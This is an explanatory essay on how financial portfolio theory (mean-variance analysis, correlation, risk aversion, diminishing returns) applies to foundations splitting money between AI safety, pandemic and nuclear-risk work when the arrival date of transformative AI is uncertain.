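# Financial portfolio theory and the funding of catastrophic-risk work under uncertain AI timelines

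## Portfolio theory and the funding choice it is applied to

Portfolio theory is the branch of financial economics that studies how to divide money among assets whose future returns are uncertain. The economist Harry Markowitz set out its basic form in 1952. Its main lesson is that investors should judge an asset by its effect on their whole portfolio of holdings, not only by its own prospects. People who fund work on preventing global catastrophes have borrowed this vocabulary and talk about portfolios of grants, diversifying and hedging. Hedging means holding something because it pays off when everything else does badly. Funders use these terms most often when discussing transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the best use of a grant depends on when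 it does.

### Three uses for the same money

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on making a global catastrophe less likely. It could pay for AI safety work that matters only if transformative AI comes soon, such as some technical research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that research on today's machine-learning methods is more likely to apply to transformative AI if that AI arrives before the methods change. Another example is advising people who already hold influential posts, since there would be no time to train new ones. The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set up a team in 2025 to work out what to do if transformative AI comes within a few years. Its other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines", according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

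The foundation could instead pay for slower AI work, such as building a research field, starting an organisation or training students. The philosopher Toby Ord lists many such projects in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He reckons a book needs about five years to have real influence, and fields take longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If transformative AI had arrived two years after that meeting, little of the field would have existed in time to help.

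The money could instead go to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The value of this work also depends on when transformative AI arrives, because that affects how long the world must live with those risks. Suppose a programme permanently cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war by 0.01 percentage points, and transformative AI either removes the danger of such a war or makes it irrelevant. If the AI arrives in five years, the programme will have cut the total chance of such a war by about 0.05 percentage points. If it arrives in fifty, the cut will be nearly 0.5 points, about ten times as much for the same money.

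That example depends heavily on the assumption that AI settles the matter. A reply in the discussion *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects* explains why some such assumption is needed. If nothing ever reduces the underlying risk, preventing a war this decade mostly postpones it, so the case that preventing nuclear war has overwhelming value relies on safe AI, or some other remedy, coming later. The reply suggests comparing direct work on safe AI with preventing nuclear war to gain more years in which to develop it. Which is better depends heavily on AI timelines. Pandemic work is harder to classify, since AI may itself make pandemics worse. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity*, from 2026, lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the threats it covers, and a defence against those could be needed very soon.

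An AI timeline is the time until transformative AI arrives, or someone's probability distribution over the arrival date. These distributions are wide. Ord's has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval also extends past 2050. Replying to Ord, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they can't be compared directly. But a funder who takes any of them seriously has to allow for both an early-AI world, where transformative AI comes soon, and a late-AI world, where it doesn't.

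Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. The 2026 estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $1.8 billion for AI safety, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that. Other funders are far smaller. Manifund, a platform for small and fast grants, accounts for about $6 million. "Portfolio" may not mean the same thing for funders of such different sizes.

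### How funders use the word

In a 2017 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute recommended a "portfolio approach" to work on AI, in which people discuss what mix of work would suit the range of possible AI timelines. Ord writes of each person's contribution to humanity's portfolio. Others argued in 2026 that spreading AI safety money over uncorrelated approaches directly applies portfolio theory.

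The term also has other uses. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a 2026 announcement, uses it as a venture capitalist would, describing a batch of early-stage grants of which most will achieve little, while an occasional big success "pays for the portfolio". In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) raises a question about donors' investment portfolios. He asks how exposed AI safety funding is to a crash in the value of AI companies, since many of the donors hold their wealth in those companies.

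Not everyone accepts the comparison. *Longtermists should work on AI*, written for people who give great weight to the far future, describes the "portfolio approach" as splitting resources among causes because nobody is sure which matters most. It grants that this makes sense when the causes are comparable, or when each extra dollar in a cause achieves less than the one before, but argues that AI's lead over the next priority is too large for either consideration to matter much. This dispute doesn't involve variance, which is where the argument for diversifying starts in finance. Cotton-Barratt doesn't ask people to estimate variance either, only the probability of each scenario, what work could achieve in it, and how quickly returns to further work diminish.

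### Markowitz's rule

*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins by rejecting the rule that an investor should just maximise expected return. An asset's expected return is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A portfolio's expected return is the average of its assets' expected returns, weighted by the share of the money in each, so it can't be higher than that of the best asset. An investor who follows the rule therefore puts everything into the best asset or, if several tie for best, into any mixture of them, which is no better than holding one of them alone.

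That was enough for Markowitz to reject the rule, because "diversification is both observed and sensible". He assumed that investors should spread their money and looked for a rule consistent with that, so his argument doesn't show that a charitable funder should spread its money too.

His replacement treats expected return as good and variance of return as bad. Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the return. An asset that returns either +30% or -10% with equal probability has an expected return of 10%. Each outcome is 20 percentage points from that, so the standard deviation is 20% and the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

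Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. Usually there are many such portfolios, and the investor must still choose among them. Textbooks make the choice with a single formula, which the investor tries to make as large as possible:

U = E - (A/2) × V

Here E is the portfolio's expected return, V is its variance and A measures how much the investor dislikes variance. An investor with A = 0 is risk-neutral and maximizes expected return alone, which is the rule Markowitz rejected.

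Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example with a safe asset paying 7% and a risky one with an expected return of 15% and a standard deviation of 22%. The best share to put in the risky asset is its extra return divided by the product of its variance and A, the investor's risk aversion, which comes to about 1.65/A. The share is 41% for an investor with A = 4 and 83% for one with A = 2. If A is below about 1.65, the share exceeds 100% and the investor borrows money to buy more of the risky asset.

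### Two assets

With two risky assets, their variances are not enough to give the variance of the mixture. One also has to know whether they tend to do well and badly together. Covariance measures this: for each possible outcome, multiply the first asset's distance from its expected return by the second's, then take the average. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, written ρ, which runs from -1 (always opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (always together). If a share x of the money goes into asset 1 and the rest into asset 2, the portfolio's variance is

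V = x²σ₁² + (1 - x)²σ₂² + 2x(1 - x)ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two assets.

Suppose both assets are like the one above, returning +30% or -10% with equal chances, and the investor holds half of each. At a correlation of 1, the assets always have the same return, so the portfolio's standard deviation stays at 20%. At a correlation of 0, the portfolio earns 30% a quarter of the time, loses 10% a quarter of the time, and earns 10% the other half, when one asset does well and the other does badly. Its standard deviation falls to 14.1%. At a correlation of -1, one asset gains 30% whenever the other loses 10%, so the portfolio always earns 10% and its standard deviation is zero. Diversification is well regarded because it can reduce risk in this way without lowering the expected return, which is 10% in all three cases.

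That benefit depends on the assets being equally good. If one is much riskier than the other, adding some of it reduces variance only when their correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, according to *Portfolio Allocation* (2009), a set of Princeton University lecture slides. With standard deviations of 20% and 40%, the limit is 0.5. Above that limit, even a small holding of the riskier asset makes the portfolio more volatile.

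If one asset has a higher expected return, spreading has a price. Let asset 1 return 10% on average and asset 2 return 8%, both with a standard deviation of 20%. The slides' general solution then simplifies to

x = 1/2 + (μ₁ - μ₂) / [2Aσ²(1 - ρ)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two expected returns and x, which cannot go above 1 without borrowing or selling short, is the share in the better asset. An investor with A = 2 puts 62.5% into asset 1 if the two are uncorrelated and 75% if their correlation is 0.5, because a second asset that moves with the first gives less protection. An investor who minds variance much less, with A = 0.5, puts everything into asset 1 in both cases. So the mathematics of diversification can recommend holding a single asset, and a modest gap in expected return is sometimes enough to bring that about.

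### Many assets and the risk that remains

Holding more assets helps, but only up to a point. Suppose an investor divides the money equally among N assets that all have the same standard deviation σ, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The portfolio's variance contains N terms for the assets' own variances, each equal to σ²/N², and N(N - 1) terms for the covariances, each equal to ρσ²/N². Added up, they give

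V = σ²[ρ + (1 - ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second part shrinks towards nothing. The first part, ρσ², doesn't depend on N at all. For assets with a standard deviation of 20%, the portfolio's standard deviation is:

| Assets held | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 14.2% |
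| No limit | 0% | 8.9% | 14.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an investor who goes from ten assets to a hundred gains almost nothing. (The table has no column for negative correlations because large groups of assets can't all move against one another. Two assets can be perfect opposites, but if a third is the opposite of the first, it must move with the second.)

Diversification averages out project-specific (idiosyncratic) risk, such as the chance that one company's factory burns down. Common (systematic) risk remains because it affects many holdings at once, as a recession does. Markowitz thought a portfolio of sixty different railway securities was less well diversified than one of the same size that mixed railways with utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly at the same time. His later article *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) describes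 a "law of the average covariance": the tendency of holdings to move together limits what diversification can achieve, however many holdings there are.

The distinction changes which assets count as risky. In the standard model of a stock market, which the Princeton slides derive, investors earn no extra return for bearing a company's project-specific risk, because they can eliminate it by holding other shares as well. They earn a premium only for the part of the company's risk that moves with the market as a whole, which someone must bear however the shares are divided among investors. A very volatile share can therefore add almost no risk to a broadly diversified portfolio, and its risk should be measured by its covariance with the other holdings.

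### Why investors dislike risk

None of this would matter to an investor who didn't mind variance. The usual explanation for minding it is that extra money adds less to a person's life the more they already have. The first $50,000 a year buys food and a home, and the next $50,000 buys a better kitchen. *Risk and Risk-Aversion Part 1* (2025), a set of teaching notes from Tulane University, concludes that losing $10,000 therefore hurts more than winning $10,000 pleases. Such a person turns down a fair bet because the dollars they could lose are worth more to them than the dollars they could win.

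Curvature is how fast the value of an extra unit falls as the total rises. Economists measure it with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written η. In the standard family of utility functions, the value of one more dollar is proportional to wealth raised to the power -η. At η = 0, value is linear, and an extra dollar is worth the same at any level of wealth. At η = 1, value is logarithmic, and doubling someone's wealth halves the value of their next dollar. At η = 2, doubling their wealth cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter.

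Suppose a coin toss will leave someone with either $50,000 or $150,000, an average of $100,000. If η = 0, the spread doesn't matter to them, so they would want at least $100,000 for certain instead. If η = 1, they would accept about $86,600, and if η = 2, $75,000. A higher η means the value of money is more curved, so they will give up more to avoid the gamble.

The A in the mean-variance formula comes from this curvature. For gambles that are small relative to a person's wealth, with returns written as fractions of that wealth, A is roughly equal to η. The Princeton slides also give a case where the formula is exact. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a person's dislike of a gamble of fixed dollar size doesn't change with wealth, then maximising their expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome) is the same as maximising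 the mean minus a multiple of the variance. So within the theory, people dislike variance because extra money is worth less to them as they get richer, and no separate preference for stability is needed.

### What the theory takes for granted

Markowitz noted in a footnote that his argument against the expected-return rule assumes that an asset's return doesn't depend on the investor's own portfolio. This is close enough to true for most people buying shares, since buying a hundred shares in a railway doesn't change what the railway earns. The assumption can fail for a foundation that supplies more than half of a field's money, because its own spending can use up the best projects.

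He also assumed that the investor could reasonably estimate expected returns and covariances. As a first attempt, he suggested taking figures from some past period and adjusting them by judgement. Investors have a long record of share prices to start from, but funders have no record of earlier arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate how the returns on a grant for an early-AI world vary with those on a grant for a late-AI world.

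Markowitz thought his mean-variance rule suited investment better than speculation. Mean and variance don't show whether a spread comes from a small chance of an enormous gain or a small chance of a ruinous loss, and he acknowledged that someone who cares about the difference might accept a fair bet his rule would reject. In his 1976 article, he was not troubled by this where mean and variance closely approximate what the investor values. It isn't obvious that they do for a fund that expects a few very successful grants to justify all its others, or for one trying to prevent a single disaster.

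Markowitz's most basic premise is that the investor owns the portfolio, spends the proceeds and benefits less from each additional dollar. A foundation makes grants to benefit other people, many of them not yet born, and other funders are spending on the same problems. The return it seeks is an averted catastrophe. These differences raise the question of which of an investor's reasons for diversifying still apply to a foundation.

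## What counts as return and risk when the goal is survival

The return on a share can take many values, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would therefore count as a failure even if humanity stayed alive. Survival in this sense doesn't require lasting for ever. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will end humanity eventually, so extinction counts as a catastrophe to prevent only if it comes early.

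### An outcome with two values

Suppose a funder cares only about survival, and scores survival as 1 and catastrophe as 0. If survival has probability p, the expected score is also p. The variance depends on the same number:

V = p(1 - p)² + (1 - p)p² = p(1 - p)

At p = 0.8 the variance is 0.16, and no project can change the variance without also changing the probability of survival. Markowitz's investors could choose between portfolios with equal expected returns and different variances. This funder can't, so it has no way to accept a lower expected return in exchange for a safer result.

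Disliking risk doesn't change the ranking of projects either. Let u(S) be the value the funder places on survival and u(C) the value it places on catastrophe. Its expected utility is

p × u(S) + (1 - p) × u(C) = u(C) + p × [u(S) - u(C)]

The bracket is a positive constant for anyone who prefers survival, so the option with the highest p always ranks first. Curvature doesn't affect the ranking when there are only two possible totals. Some decision theories give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities, but they produce the same ranking as long as the weight on survival rises with p.

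The mean-variance formula is a poor guide here and can give absurd results, because survival is neither a small gamble nor a normally distributed one. Raising the probability of survival from 30% to 40% also raises the variance from 0.21 to 0.24, so with A = 8 the formula's score falls from -0.54 to -0.56.

The same reasoning covers grants whose effects are uncertain. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival. One grant would add 1 percentage point for certain. Another would add 3 points if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, and the two are equally likely. The uncertain grant would raise the chance of survival to 83% or leave it at 80%, which averages to 81.5%, while the safe grant would raise it to 81%. An investor might accept a lower expected return to avoid that uncertainty, but a funder who wants survival should take the uncertain grant. So not knowing when AI will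 arrive isn't, by itself, a reason to split money between the two. The funder might still do so because later grants of one kind achieve less than earlier ones, or because it hates the thought of having made no difference.

### Futures that differ in quality

All of this assumes that one surviving future is as good as another. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rejects that assumption. It splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P₀ and K₀ are their levels if the funder wastes its money, and P₁ and K₁ their levels if it acts. Then

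Gain = (P₁ - P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ - K₀)

The paper's example is a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but would make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If K₀ is 1, the first part of the gain is 0.01 and the second is -0.05. Maxipok favours creating this government, although doing so lowers expected value by 0.04. Even a risk-neutral funder would therefore go wrong by looking only at P.

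The size of the error in the two-outcome argument depends on how much surviving futures differ in value. The argument still holds approximately if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody can move them out of those two groups. Forethought doubts that futures divide so neatly. For example, a permanent dictator could want almost anything, so the resulting society could fall anywhere between terrible and excellent. A reply in the discussion of *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker version of the division, in which most lasting changes that move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. On that view, many flawed futures should be grouped with the catastrophes.

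If some outcomes fall between catastrophe and the best possible future, the curvature of the funder's utility function matters again. In an invented example, catastrophe scores 0 and the best possible future scores 100. A cautious plan gives a 90% chance of a future worth 50. An ambitious plan gives an 80% chance of survival, with the surviving future equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. Their expected scores are 45 and 48, so a risk-neutral funder picks the ambitious plan. A funder with η = 0.5, who values each future by the square root of its score, picks the cautious plan, because its expected value is then 6.4, compared with 5.8 for the ambitious one.

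More curvature doesn't always make the spread matter more, though. If the value of the future levels off at a ceiling that a decent civilisation would easily approach, most surviving futures are about equally good, and the choice again depends mainly on p. Forethought considers this one of the better defences of Maxipok but ultimately finds it inadequate.

Risk aversion can even count against survival. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers four futures: long and happy, mediocre, early extinction, and long and miserable. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. He assigns illustrative probabilities of 1 in 100 to extinction, 1 in 100,000 to the happy future, 1 in 10 million to the miserable one, and nearly all the rest to the mediocre one. Making extinction less likely raises the chances of the other three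 in proportion, which greatly raises expected value because the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one.

A theory that gives extra weight to the worst cases can reverse that verdict. One such rule raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power 1.5. The happy future's 1 in 100,000 chance then counts as about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's 1 in 10 million chance counts as about 1 in 7 million. Under this rule, preventing extinction looks harmful because it adds to the chance of the miserable future. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we should by default be cautious in this way when a decision mainly affects future people.

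Pettigrew expects many readers to blame the moral premises for the result, and doesn't say that anyone should act on it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work directly on the dangers humanity will face than to bring about its end. That seems right for a funder that can work on the quality of the future as well as its length. But the case still shows that a funder can't conclude from risk aversion alone that it should spend more on survival, because it first has to say whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

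Improving the quality of surviving futures may also offer more potential gain than making survival more likely, as Forethought's *Better Futures* argues. Suppose survival has an 80% chance and the average surviving future achieves 10% of what the best one would. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise expected value only from 8% of the best possible to 10%. Doubling the quality of surviving futures instead would raise it to 16%. These figures are illustrative, and they don't show which improvement is cheaper.

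### Risks multiply

Returns on shares add up, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, but to survive, humanity has to escape every catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk from AI is 20%, the risk from everything else is 5%, and the two are independent. The chance of surviving both is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

Cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both risks from 0.80 × 0.95 to 0.81 × 0.95, a gain of 0.95 points. Cutting the other risk by one point raises it to 0.80 × 0.96, a gain of 0.80 points. Each improvement helps only if the other catastrophe doesn't happen, so work on the smaller risk loses a fifth of its value because of the 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. Reducing one risk therefore makes work on the other more valuable. If AI risk falls to 10%, for example, cutting the other risk by a point adds 0.90 points.

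The arithmetic only weakly supports working on both risks at once. If every point of reduction costs the same, the funder should spend everything on AI risk until it has fallen from 20% to 5%, the level of the other risk, and then divide the money. With enough money for ten points, spending it all on AI gives a 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, chance of survival, while an even split gives 85%. In a discussion of his study with Zhu and Griffiths on how people divide resources among several risks, Elga agreed that the interaction between risks makes very little difference when all of them are close to zero. At 1% and 0.5%, for example, each point of reduction in either risk adds at least 0.99 points to the chance of survival. Differences in cost would usually far outweigh the effect of the interaction.

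Other risks make a much larger difference over many centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1% of its existing level, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a constant risk of extinction in every century. If that risk is r in total, of which b is biological, the programme adds this many expected years of life:

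10¹² × 0.01b / [r(r - 0.01b)]

Because b is small, this is roughly proportional to b/r². The first r appears because a higher total risk shortens the future that the programme protects. The second appears because the programme acts in every century, and a higher risk makes humanity less likely to reach the later ones. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost stays at $18 to $50. At 20%, it rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.

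The calculation depends on the danger staying at the same level. Thorstad mentions the rival "Time of Perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. AI could make this hypothesis true by ending the other risks, and surviving the next few decades would then again be worth a very long future.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In these examples, a second danger lowers the value of averting the first. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) found the opposite for disasters that make people poorer without wiping them out.

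In their simplest example, η is 2 and two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. If there were only one catastrophe, society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. With the second also coming, it would give up as much as 40% to avert the first. The amount rises because people who are about to become poorer benefit more from each extra unit of consumption. They also have less to lose in absolute terms, which reduces what they would give up, but the first effect is stronger whenever η is above 1.

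Averting either catastrophe alone is worth 40% of consumption, but averting both is worth 60%, not 80%. Suppose each costs 35% to avert. Each project then passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of its remaining consumption, less than the 35% it would cost. Society does best by averting exactly one, even though averting both would still be better than averting neither.

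Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". For a catastrophe that society would give up a fraction w of consumption to avert, and that would actually cost a fraction τ, they define a benefit B and a cost K in terms of utility:

B = (1 - w)^(1-η) - 1 and K = (1 - τ)^(1-η) - 1

Society should choose the set of projects that makes (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s) as large as possible. Choosing projects one at a time, best first, can miss the best set. In one of the paper's examples, a large project has K = 0.5 and B = 1, and two smaller ones each have K = 0.25 and B = 0.6. The large project is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33, but all three together score 1.37, and the two smaller ones alone score 1.41.

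They also try rough numbers for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η = 2, society should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, it should avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate change joins the list because a climate catastrophe is rare but very severe. They call the inputs "speculative and largely illustrative", so how much the list changes with η is more informative than which dangers are on it. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), society can judge each project alone.

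Much of this doesn't apply to a foundation. The costs multiply because the projects take a noticeable share of world consumption, and current spending on AI safety is far less than 0.01% of that. The result matters more to a government planning to spend several per cent of national income on preventing disasters. But a foundation still needs to ask what the other catastrophes would leave behind. A pandemic that most people survive can make it more valuable to protect them from a later famine, whereas extinction would leave nobody to protect.

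Martin and Pindyck's model can't simply include extinction as a very large loss, because with η above 1 utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. To include deaths, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) uses estimates of how much people pay for small reductions in their chance of dying. It finds that society would give up more than 10% of consumption to avert future pandemics, partly because society also faces economic disasters. The paper also describes a "dead anyway" effect, in which people who are unlikely to survive have less reason to save their money and so will pay more for a given improvement in their odds. This effect could give a foundation a reason to spend sooner, but it doesn't help the foundation choose which risk to spend on.

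### How AI's arrival date sets the return on other work

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Bostrom's terms "state risk" for a risk that builds up each year the world is exposed to it, such as nuclear war, and "step risk" for a risk that comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. It assumes that a superintelligence with beneficial goals would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. On that assumption, the later such a superintelligence arrives, the more years of other risks there are to reduce, as with the nuclear programme described earlier.

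Suppose those other risks come to 0.1% a year, and a programme starting now halves them until AI arrives. After T years, it has raised the chance of survival by

0.9995^T - 0.999^T

If AI arrives in 5 years, the saving is about 0.25 percentage points. If it arrives in 50, the saving is about 2.4 points. If the 5-year case has a probability of 70% and the 50-year case 30%, they contribute 0.17 and 0.72 points to the expected saving, so about 80% of it comes from the less likely case. Even at 90% and 10%, the 50-year case would contribute slightly more than half. A funder can therefore expect AI to come soon while most of the expected value of its nuclear work depends on AI coming late.

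The figures are illustrative, and 0.1% a year is high for any one danger. It comes to about 9.5% a century, slightly more than Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply for all non-AI risks combined. His estimate for nuclear war alone is about 0.1% a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. A lower rate would shrink both savings but barely change the late-AI world's share of them.

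Accounting for the risk from AI itself raises the late-AI world's share. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that an AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines because society has more time to prepare. If AI risk were 30% in the 5-year world and 10% in the 50-year world, the late-AI world's share would rise to about 84%. But a future reached late may be worth less. The same note, which Forethought describes as rough, estimates that the future is 55% to 90% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2045, mainly because authoritarian states would have more influence later. It also estimates that the future is 30% to 50% more valuable with full automation by 2035 than by 2027. Cutting the late-AI world's value by a third would lower its share in the original example only to about 73%.

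### If AI doesn't simply end the other risks

Other assumptions matter much more. The table keeps the 70% and 30% odds and changes one other assumption at a time. Savings are in percentage points of survival probability.

| Illustrative assumption | Saving if AI comes in 5 years | Saving if AI comes in 50 years | Late-AI world's share of expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 2.4 | 81% |
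| The programme works for only 5 years | 0.25 | 0.24 | 29% |
| Other risks rise to 1% a year in the last 5 years before AI | 2.4 | 4.4 | 44% |
| AI has an even chance of leaving other risks unchanged (counting the next 50 years) | 1.3 | 2.4 | 44% |

A programme whose effects end after five years saves about the same amount in both worlds, so most of its expected value comes from the more likely world. A treaty that lasts for decades and a stockpile that expires belong in different rows, even if both protect people from the same danger.

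The third row is based on a concern raised in Forethought's note that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. Early AI systems could make it easier to engineer a pandemic before better ones provide defences, and great powers may be more likely to fight while each fears the other will pull ahead. If so, pandemic and nuclear work could be urgent in an early-AI world. Forethought offers no figure for the increase, so the tenfold jump in the table is only a test of how much the answer could change.

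A constant yearly rate may also be the wrong model for engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats them as a transition risk that comes with new technology. If the dangerous technology would take ten years to mature without AI's help, and AI arrives in five years and ends the danger, a defence against that technology achieves nothing. But if AI brings the technology forward to next year, the same defence could be valuable whether AI timelines are short or long.

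The last row covers the possibility that AI transforms the economy without making anyone safer from nuclear weapons. If AI were certain to leave the other risks unchanged, its arrival date would not affect how much the programme saves from them, which would be 2.4 points over fifty years in both worlds. A funder who wants to use timelines to value its nuclear or pandemic work therefore needs a view on how AI will affect those risks, as well as on when it will arrive.

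## Diminishing returns as a reason to split a budget

Even a risk-neutral funder can have a good reason to split its budget. Funders tend to pick the best projects of each kind first, so each additional dollar spent on that kind does less good than the one before. Tomasik (2013) notes that the best charity for a donor's first dollar may no longer be the best after the donor has given it $100,000, because by then it has hired its strongest staff and started its most important projects. He expects this to matter a lot for small, new charities and very little for large ones that can absorb more money.

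### Equal marginal value

The economist Philip Trammell states the general rule in *Against much financial risk tolerance*. A philanthropist should fund the most important area until the marginal value of money there falls to that of the next-best area, then fund both, adding further areas in the same way. At the best split, the last dollar does the same amount of good in every funded area. Otherwise, moving a dollar from the worse use to the better one would do more good. An area gets nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

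Suppose AI safety research starts out doing 10 units of good per million dollars, and the figure falls by 1 with each million spent. Pandemic work starts at 7 and falls at the same rate. A funder with $10 million should put $6.5 million into AI safety and $3.5 million into pandemics, at which point both do 3.5 units per million. That achieves about 62 units in total, compared with 60 for an even split and 50 for spending everything on AI safety. With only $3 million, the funder should spend it all on AI safety.

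Splitting a budget makes sense only if each organisation gets enough money to operate. Tomasik points out that a new charity's first funding determines whether it can start at all. If neither of two organisations can open on half its budget, giving each half achieves nothing, and the funder should pay for one in full.

### Work that helps in only one world

Now suppose there are two kinds of work. One helps only in the early-AI world and the other only in the late-AI world. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two worlds, and x₁ and x₂ the total spending on work for each. If a world comes about, the marginal value of spending on it is k × x^(-η), where k sets the work's conditional impact, the good a dollar does if that timeline turns out true. The funder has to multiply this by the world's probability, because otherwise the dollar is wasted. At the best split,

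q₁k₁x₁^(-η) = q₂k₂x₂^(-η)

and so

x₁/x₂ = (q₁k₁ / q₂k₂)^(1/η)

Budget shares are proportional to (probability × conditional impact) raised to the power 1/η. The funder here is risk-neutral, and the curvature η, though defined as before, now describes how quickly good projects run out rather than anyone's attitude to risk.

The table gives the shares, early-AI work first, when the early-AI world has a probability of 70%.

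| Curvature η | Equal conditional impact | Late-AI work has twice the conditional impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 91/9 | 60/40 |
| 0.5 | 84/16 | 58/42 |
| 1 | 70/30 | 54/46 |
| 2 | 60/40 | 52/48 |

Splitting the budget in proportion to the probabilities is therefore right only when returns are logarithmic and both kinds of work have equal conditional impact. As η approaches 0, the whole budget goes to whichever work has the higher product of probability and conditional impact. As η grows, the split approaches 50/50 and the funder's estimates matter less. Doubling the conditional impact of late-AI work shifts about a quarter of the budget toward it at η = 0.5, but less than a tenth at η = 2.

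These are shares of what all funders together spend on the two kinds of work, so a small funder may do best to give only to whichever kind is underfunded. The formula never gives any kind of work a share of zero, because it treats the first dollar spent on it as infinitely valuable. This is a quirk of the mathematics, so it doesn't justify funding everything.

Some work helps in both the early-AI and late-AI worlds. Suppose a dollar of it does as much in each world as f dollars of specialised work. Once specialised spending is split optimally, one more specialised dollar has the same expected value, m, whichever world it is for. A general-purpose dollar is then worth fm from each world, or 2fm in total, so it beats a specialised dollar if f is above one half, whatever the odds of the two worlds and the value of η.

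### Why mean-variance analysis can give a similar split

Mean-variance analysis can also recommend a mixture when returns don't diminish. Suppose every dollar of early-AI work does one unit of good if AI comes early, which has a 70% chance, and every dollar of late-AI work does one unit if it comes late. A risk-neutral funder puts everything into early-AI work. A funder who uses the mean-variance formula with A = 2 puts 74% into early-AI work and the rest into late-AI work, because each does good only when the other doesn't, so funding both reduces variance.

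The 74/26 split is close to the 70/30 split for logarithmic returns, but it reduces the expected good. It produces about 0.6 units per dollar on average, compared with 0.7 for early-AI work alone. When returns diminish, splitting raises the expected total.

The scale of spending and the spread of outcomes would show whether the reason to split a budget is diminishing returns or a dislike of variance. In the earlier example, if other funders had already put $5 million into AI safety research, its marginal value would start at 5 instead of 10, and the funder with $10 million should switch to $4 million for AI safety and $6 million for pandemics, even though the uncertainty is unchanged. If instead every AI safety project became a gamble with equal odds of doing twice as much good as expected or none, the risk-neutral funder would keep the same split, but a funder who dislikes variance would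 move money out of AI safety.

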